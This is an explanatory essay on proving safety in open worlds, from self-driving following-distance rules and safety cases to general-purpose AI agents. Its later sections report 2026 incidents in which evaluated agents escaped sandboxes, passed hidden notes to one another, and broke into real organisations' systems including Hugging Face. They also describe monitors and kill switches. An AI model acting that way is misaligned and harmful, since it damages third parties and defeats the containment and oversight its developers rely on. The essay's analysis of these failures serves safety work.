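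A car also needs to distinguish new objects from familiar ones only when they require different actions. If a mannequin and a pedestrian produce identical images, the car can't tell them apart, but it can brake for both. A plastic bag and a rock that produce the same sensor readings on a fast motorway are a problem, because braking hard for the bag may cause a crash, and so may hitting the rock.

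Dietterich states his third premise as a belief, without proof, but Fang and colleagues' theorem on the limits of detecting unknown inputs supports it. Dietterich thinks the best anyone can do is train representations that capture all the known variety.

His conclusion holds for proofs without assumptions, and the argument for it doesn't need to involve perception. A proof shows what follows from a description of the world, but it can't show that the description is correct. The same limit applies to proofs about bridges, which people still rely on every day. A more useful question is which assumptions a proof needs and how often they fail.

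### A narrower claim

Manheim agreed that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, but he had argued that engineers could prove that a car won't cause accidents as long as certain assumptions hold. They would start with a small operating system whose code they had proved free of certain errors, add measured failure rates for the sensors, and restrict the car to driving rules with a safety proof. He compared this to proving that a program has no memory errors, which is worth doing even though it won't stop a con artist from tricking an employee into giving up a password.

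Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could shrink them. Manheim liked the idea and changed the title of his article to match.

A simple inequality shows why the assumptions matter so much. If a proof limits the probability of harm to *ε* while its assumptions hold, then

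$$P(\text{harm}) \leq \varepsilon + P(\text{some assumption fails})$$

If *ε* is one in a billion and the assumptions fail on one trip in 1,000, the proof guarantees only that the risk of harm per trip is at most about 1 in 1,000. Reducing *ε* to zero would hardly improve that limit. The true risk may be much lower, since a failed assumption doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that.

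The last term includes every way the description could be wrong, listed or not. Some assumptions are easy to test separately. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative braking tests without a weak stop would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one stop in 10,000 is weak. There is no similar test for the assumption that nothing relevant is missing from the description.

### Keeping a safe distance

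Much of the argument was about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. One rule is not to hit another car from behind, so the rear car, at speed *v*_r, must leave enough room to stop even if the front car, at speed *v*_f, brakes as hard as the rules assume it can.

The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*_max. The minimum safe distance is

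$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 1 second, and *a* is 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², then

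$$d = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 56.5 \text{ metres}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe. At that moment the rear car starts its response, and the formula leaves it enough room to restore a safe distance or stop. If it stops, it may not drive off until the distance is safe again, so the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

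The result depends on the assumed values, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Response takes 2 seconds | 91.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Suppose the rear car stays 56.5 metres behind the front car, but worn tyres limit its braking to 3 m/s². If the other worst-case assumptions hold, it hits the stationary front car at 11 m/s, or about 25 mph. This crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

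Engineers can drop the assumption about the front car's brakes by treating every car ahead as if it could stop instantly, but dropping the assumption can make a car less useful. The gap grows by 25 metres, so a full lane of 5-metre cars would carry about 830 cars an hour instead of 1,170. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to choose reasonable values.

The number of assumptions is a poor measure of progress. When critics objected to Manheim's description of RSS, he added exceptions for meteors, lightning and pedestrians who jump in front of a car. This made his list longer but did not change the theorem. Progress would mean proving the same result from weaker assumptions.

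### Checking the assumptions on the road

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the RSS distance rules with a theorem prover. They also used the proof to generate monitors, which compare the car's measured movements with those the equations allow. If the measurements fit, the safety result applies to what the car has just done.

A monitor can still warn too late. If nobody has tested the worn tyres in a hard stop, the monitor can detect their weakness only when the car brakes hard, and by then the gap is already too short.

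Engineers also have to decide what the car should do after a warning. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe a learning system that is limited to actions with a safety proof as long as the monitor finds that the model fits. When the model doesn't fit, the system may choose any action, because the proof no longer identifies safe ones. The designers then reward it for returning to conditions the model predicts correctly. In experiments it returned quickly, but Fulton and Platzer say no guarantee holds outside the model unless someone can limit how far reality departs from it.

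They also describe a system that starts with several models and obeys the restrictions of every model its observations haven't ruled out. This protects the system while more than one model is still possible. But the designers still have to supply the models, and the true one may not be among them.

The RSS rules also need correct information about where other cars are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, and propose at least two independent sensing systems so that they can validate each with far less data. Suppose each system misses a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, both miss the same object about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both miss the same object about once in 3 million hours, more than 300 times the target rate.

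### Pedestrians and responsibility

One critic in the discussion with Manheim objected that RSS didn't mention pedestrians. Manheim replied that the original paper covers them. It requires cars to give way on residential streets, and to brake for someone who steps into the road at a safe distance even if the car has priority. The critic then objected that the proof assumes pedestrians behave reasonably too, but many don't.

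Manheim answered that the proof concerns who causes an accident. A car surrounded by traffic can't stop another driver from hitting it, so a guarantee against all accidents is impossible. RSS turns the legal "duty of care" into formulas that define what a careful driver may assume about other people. In response to the criticism, Manheim corrected a sentence that said such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors failed, changing "have" to "cause".

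This standard is reasonable for a car that someone hits from behind, but less satisfactory for children. Suppose the rules assume that pedestrians move at no more than 1.5 m/s, and a child is hidden 3 metres to the side of the car's path. A car at 10 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.75 seconds. At the assumed speed, the child takes 2 seconds to reach the car's path, by which time the car has stopped. A child who runs at 4 m/s gets there in 0.75 seconds, when the car is still moving at 8 m/s. The child may be to blame under the formulas, but parents will still want the car to drive more slowly near a school.

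Blame can also be hard to assign. If a car slides on ice, the cause might be its speed, its tyres or the city's failure to salt the road. A proof about responsibility depends on definitions that settle such questions, and manufacturers have an interest in definitions that place the blame elsewhere. RSS is still useful for checking whether a car keeps a safe distance, but this does not prove that the car is safe around people.

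### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from cars to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts, all of which appear in simple form in the following-distance example.

| Part | What it does | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect the world | Equations for speed, distance and braking |
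| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No collision from behind |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | The proof and the program that checks it |

The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. If neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable as computation increases.

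They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. According to figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but a bridge has far fewer ways to affect the world than a general AI system. Bridge engineers also add safety margins because they don't expect their theory to be exact.

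The proposal requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification. This is a demanding closed-world assumption. To allow for error, Dalrymple and colleagues permit several world models, with or without probabilities for each. They also recommend conservative over-approximation where feasible, so that the model allows everything that can really happen and more. For example, a model in which the front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² covers a real car that brakes at 8 m/s².

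Over-approximation can cover objects that nobody has listed. A model in which "some object" may enter the road from the side at up to 15 m/s covers a galloping horse, even if the engineers never thought of horses. But it doesn't cover a crate that falls from a bridge, or a motorcycle at 30 m/s. The engineers can widen the model to include these, but if they widen it too far, the car will have no safe action except to stay parked.

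A critic of Manheim's article raised a similar difficulty with putting a simple, proved program between a learned driving system and the controls. The critic argued that the program would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that the program mostly has to limit speed and check distances before a lane change. That seems right if the car has perceived its surroundings correctly, but Dietterich's objection was about perception.

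Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the verifier's work easier, but it doesn't make the world model more complete. A faster prover would have established the 56.5-metre figure sooner, but it still would not have detected the worn tyres.

### What infra-Bayesianism offers

Ordinary Bayesian learning has a similar problem with incomplete models. Its usual guarantees require a "grain of truth", meaning that the learner must give the true description of the world some probability from the start. A computer can't hold a complete description of a world that contains the computer itself, so realistic learners don't meet this requirement.

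Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing around 2020, relaxes it. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "Nothing enters the road from the side faster than 15 m/s" can be true even if the learner has no description of horses or scooters.

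To decide what to do, the learner finds the worst expected result of each action over the set *C*, then chooses the action whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\text{action}} \; \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{value of the action}]$$

Suppose the chance that an unidentified object will move into the road is between 0.1% and 30%. A collision is a loss of 100 units, and slowing down prevents it at a loss of 1. The expected loss from driving on is then between 0.1 and 30. The worst case is 30 for driving on and 1 for slowing down, so the car slows down. A car that used only the 0.1% figure would drive on, because its expected loss would be 0.1 rather than 1.

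Manheim supports research on infra-Bayesianism because he thinks it is critical to consider hypotheses outside one's model, though he doesn't think his narrow claim about cars requires the theory. Infra-Bayesianism makes it possible to learn from a partial description without assuming it is complete. But what the description does say must still be true. If something enters the road at 30 m/s, the hypothesis that nothing enters faster than 15 m/s is false, and guarantees based on it no longer apply.

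### Recording doubts in a safety case

A proof usually becomes one piece of evidence in a safety case, which also has to justify the proof's assumptions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether the safety case's argument is complete and valid. The doubt may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the main claim, or whether the argument will still hold over time.

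Engineers can record these doubts in a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. Suppose the safety argument contains the claim that the car can always brake at 4 m/s². In the confidence argument, engineers give reasons to believe the claim, list the remaining doubts, such as worn tyres, and explain why these are too small to matter. The remaining doubts are called assurance deficits.

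Someone can then ask how much confidence the confidence argument deserves, and so on without end. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* deals with this by ranking uncertainty on four levels, from ordinary chance up to ignorance of how the system and its surroundings work. Missing possibilities belong to the top level, where reliable numbers are impossible and people have to rely on judgement. A safety case that reports "99% confidence" therefore can't have measured the uncertainty they create. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) proposes combining several extensions to conventional safety arguments, and claims only that these may "go some way" towards closing the gaps.

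A defeater is a specific doubt or objection that would weaken or overturn a claim in a safety case. It identifies a weakness in the argument that the system is safe, unlike a fault tree, which shows events that contribute to an accident. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes four kinds of doubt that can remain after people have investigated the defeaters. Three come from Bloomfield and Rushby, and the paper adds a fourth, contextual doubt, for conditions outside the developer's control. The examples here apply all four to the following-distance rule.

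| Kind of doubt | What may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The reasoning may not hold together | A proof about one lane supports a claim about junctions |
| Evidential | The evidence may be weak | All the braking tests used new tyres |
| Interior | A valid step may not suit the actual use | The distance is right for dry roads, but the car drives in snow |
| Contextual | Outside conditions may differ or change | A new model of car brakes harder than 8 m/s² |

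Someone has to think of a defeater before anyone can record it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that engineers lack a structured way to find defeaters, and that safety cases often contain unstated assumptions. Reviewers also differ in expertise and tend to look for confirming evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that poor records of how people found and resolved doubts make it easier to game an audit. For example, better records would let an outsider see that nobody had tested old tyres.

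Some methods measure confidence by the share of identified doubts that engineers have resolved. A team that finds ten doubts and resolves them all gets a perfect score. If a reviewer then finds an eleventh, the score falls to 10 out of 11, although the system is no more dangerous. Teams that want a high score therefore have a reason to stop looking for doubts.

Comparing the lists of two reviewers who work separately gives a better indication of how many defeaters are missing. Suppose one finds 20 defeaters and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's list, so she has probably found about half of all the defeaters. That suggests a total of 30, of which they have found 25. But this assumes that they overlook different things. If both trained in the same department, they may miss the same defeaters, in which case the true total will be higher than 30.

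*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues that a safety case for a learned component should reflect changes in confidence after release. Subjective logic, a relative of belief functions, divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its standard formula, 98 successful checks and no failures give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. If a brake test then fails, disbelief rises and engineers can reconsider the claim. But the 0.02 depends only on the number of checks of that claim, so it doesn't account for claims missing from the safety case.

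Engineers can also reduce their dependence on any one assumption by combining different arguments for the same conclusion, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). For example, one argument might rely on strong brakes and another on a speed so low that nobody would be badly hurt in a crash. The conclusion fails only if both arguments fail. But like the two pumps, both arguments can fail from a common cause. A faulty speedometer, for example, would make the car keep too short a gap and drive too fast.

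Dietterich recommends treating safety as something people have to maintain after release, a view he takes from Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. This means watching for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes, and changing the design. He warns that the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation responsible for it.

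## General-purpose agents without a fixed operating domain

A general-purpose agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps. Its developers have no full list of its uses or its actions. One person may ask it to fill in a spreadsheet and another to look for security holes. A command line runs any program, so the agent's possible actions are as varied as the programs it could write. A self-driving car may meet anything on the road, but its designers know what the car is for and can list what it does: steer, brake, accelerate and signal.

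The agent also chooses its own steps, and its developers may never have thought of some of them. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attacked one of the few services it could reach.

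A car's operational design domain limits what a safety claim has to cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) represents this domain as a region within everything the system could experience. At the highest level of driving automation, the region covers the whole real world. An agent that accepts any request is in a similar position, because no request is outside its stated limits.

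### Training for a world that stays the same

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning neglects unlisted possibilities because its mathematics leaves them out. (By "Knightian" they mean unlisted.) Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. In its standard form, the algorithm maximises the expected value of

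$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its size. A disaster that costs 100 units then matters less than a gain of 0.01 now.

The formula has other implicit closed-world assumptions. The algorithm assumes that training and deployment are one fixed problem and that each attempt at a task is independent of the others. It also doesn't account for the thousands of copies of an agent that a company may release, which can all fail on the same day. Researchers can vary the training conditions to make an agent more robust, but someone has to choose the kinds of variation, and these form a closed list in place of the list of situations.

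Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. Their ancestors had never lived in those lakes, yet the mussels spread rapidly and clogged water intakes. On this account, every lineage is a bet on how to survive, and unplanned events eliminate the bad bets. Species keep producing new bets, which also create new problems for their neighbours, and this testing continues indefinitely.

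The comparison makes evolution look more successful than it is, because we mostly see the species that survived and overlook those that died in the ballast tanks. Lehman and colleagues themselves note that trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and then died out. Evolution filters by letting failures happen, and a developer can't copy that if one failure could be a catastrophe. She could run the filter inside a simulation, but then she has to decide what can happen there. These objections don't refute the criticism of the formalism, which doesn't depend on evolution being a good model to copy.

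### Does broad training solve the problem?

One reply is that large models already handle requests nobody foresaw, even though developers trained them with these same formalisms. Lehman and colleagues accept much of this. They think a model trained on the internet and large amounts of human feedback has seen so much that most new requests fall between familiar ones.

One objection to blending responses to familiar things is that the result isn't always the best response to something new. Suppose an agent's neural network has learned to recognise edible mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. The network would classify a new species as edible if its measurements fell among those of edible mushrooms, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new.

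They also cite ARC, a series of puzzle tests that require skills poorly covered by a model's training data. Language models had failed at ARC until shortly before the paper appeared. Their scores on the early ARC tests have since risen steeply, which supports the reply.

So AI systems may soon learn to do a new kind of task that they fail at first. But the initial low scores are what Lehman and colleagues would predict, and developers had known the format for years by the time scores rose. The scores alone can't distinguish better general ability from practice on similar puzzles. A deployed agent also has to handle a new problem when it arises, with the abilities it already has.

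### What an evaluation can support

Developers evaluate an agent by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. One success shows that the agent can do a task, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't, because someone else might succeed with a different prompt or more time. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that even the best testers can't find everything the public will find after release, and that developers should allow for this when they set their danger thresholds. This allowance would work like a pipe's safety margin, though nobody knows how large it should be.

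Claims that an agent is safe are harder to support. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything harmful. By the rule of three, it acts harmfully on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks, provided that real tasks come from the same source as the test tasks. Let *r* be this limit and *q* the share of real requests that are of kinds missing from the test. The test gives no information about those, so all it supports is

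$$\text{rate of harm} \leq (1-q)\,r + q$$

If *q* is 1%, the limit is 1.1%, eleven times what the test seemed to show. A larger test with the same kinds of task reduces *r*, but the limit never falls below 1%.

A developer could estimate *q* for ordinary users by logging requests and counting the kinds that appear only once, as in Good-Turing estimation. This won't work for people trying to misuse the agent, because they search for whatever the test omitted, and a rare request can become common within days if someone posts it online.

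An evaluation result also applies only to the set-up the developer tested. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during one evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testing the bare model, without that software and those instructions, can therefore greatly overstate the product's danger, and testing the product can greatly understate the danger of the bare model. Developers had the bare model in their own laboratories when two sets of evaluations went wrong in 2026.

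### Anthropic's open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs. Their task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text.

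Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. This error was dangerous because the prompt put no limits on where to look, on the tacit assumption that everything within reach was part of the exercise. With the connection open, the same instruction also covered other people's computers.

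Either company could have checked for the fault. Anthropic mentions testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Testing the routes would have been the most effective, because trying to open a web page from the test machine could have revealed the fault at once, while someone who read 3,000 of the runs at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed them.

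The models also encountered evidence that the assumption was false, and each responded differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. It treated later signs of real users as part of the simulation, and its harmful software ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that it had broken into a real company's system.

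Mythos 5 made the same kind of mistake as the engineer who attributes every "none" report to missed cars and pedestrians. Once it had concluded that it was in a simulation, it could interpret any new evidence to fit that conclusion. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### OpenAI's shared service

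OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation that same month. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The stated assumptions were that the agents had no internet access and that separate runs could not communicate. OpenAI had tested the sandbox. But agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandbox let them use an internal service that supplied it, on the tacit assumption that they could use the service only for that purpose. They could also use it to leave messages for one another and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat at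 the time.

This is a concrete case of Lehman and colleagues' criticism about sealed attempts. One agent left a note about a weakness it had found, and agents in other runs read the note and could use the weakness too. The runs therefore had a common cause of failure, like two pumps that draw from the same pond.

OpenAI also seems to have assumed that agents would give up on a task they couldn't solve. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

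OpenAI had several chances to discover that its assumptions were wrong, as the dates in its two reports show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees message activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings the service down, and OpenAI starts repairs |
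| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

By July some of OpenAI's staff had seen the hazard, so it was no longer unlisted. But the people in charge of the response in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This resembles the foam strikes before the loss of *Columbia* more than the plastic bag in the pump.

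The incident supports both sides of the argument about broad training. The agents solved problems that nobody had prepared them for, including how to divide work among themselves. But Lehman and colleagues define robustness as succeeding "or at least" failing gracefully, and an agent that can't do its task should stop. Some agents refused to take part. The agents' behaviour wasn't entirely spontaneous, since OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common during training, where it had sometimes earned a reward.

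### Pauses, alarms and walls

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, another agent reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

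A pause, like grounding a fleet of aircraft, protects against every cause of failure, listed or not, but only while it lasts. The decision to restart depends on a list of repairs. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

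Monitoring works like the flow meter, since an alarm can go off before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI had monitors in July but did not run them on these evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the incident with its expanded system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with that incident in mind. The September escape was a fairer test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

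OpenAI also built a counterpart to the dead man's switch. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds and blocks all such output if Control Room itself goes down. Stopping is a better safe state for a research job than for a car in the fast lane, but it doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Mythos 5's harmful software, for example, was available online for about an hour.

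OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and no longer relies on the sandbox alone. This is defence in depth, with the sandbox serving the same purpose as a reactor building. Unlike a melting reactor core, however, an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment and tell other agents what it finds. OpenAI therefore has teams of its own agents search for gaps, and they found flaws that it fixed before training resumed. These agents are a better test than a fixed list of attacks, though models from one company may overlook the same things.

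OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. Limited release partly replaces the missing operational design domain, because a company can list who may use an agent and which networks and accounts it can reach, even though nobody can list what people will ask it to do.

### Safety cases for training

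*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, OpenAI applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

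According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, attack their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and use alarms that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover deployment. Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents.

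A safety case in older industries is an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Training is harder to fit into this form than a reactor, because the model changes during the run that the case is supposed to justify. But it is easier to fit than deployment, because OpenAI owns the machines and can list the services they can reach, even though it can't list what its agents will try. A safety case for the July evaluation could have included the claim "agents can use the package service only to install software". The team that saw the messages in May could then have reported them as a defeater for that claim.

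Someone independent also has to read the case. The owner of an American nuclear plant submits its risk analysis to a regulator that can refuse the request. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. In November the company gave four outside organisations access to its models and systems, partly to find failures it had not anticipated, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations will publish reports, which is useful but weaker than a power to refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute is working on common technical practices, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute isn't trying to impose requirements.

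InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company crosses one. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Like the exclusion zones that Edward Teller's committee calculated from a reactor's power, they would require no list of failures or uses. Anyone can compare two reactors' power in kilowatts, but OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
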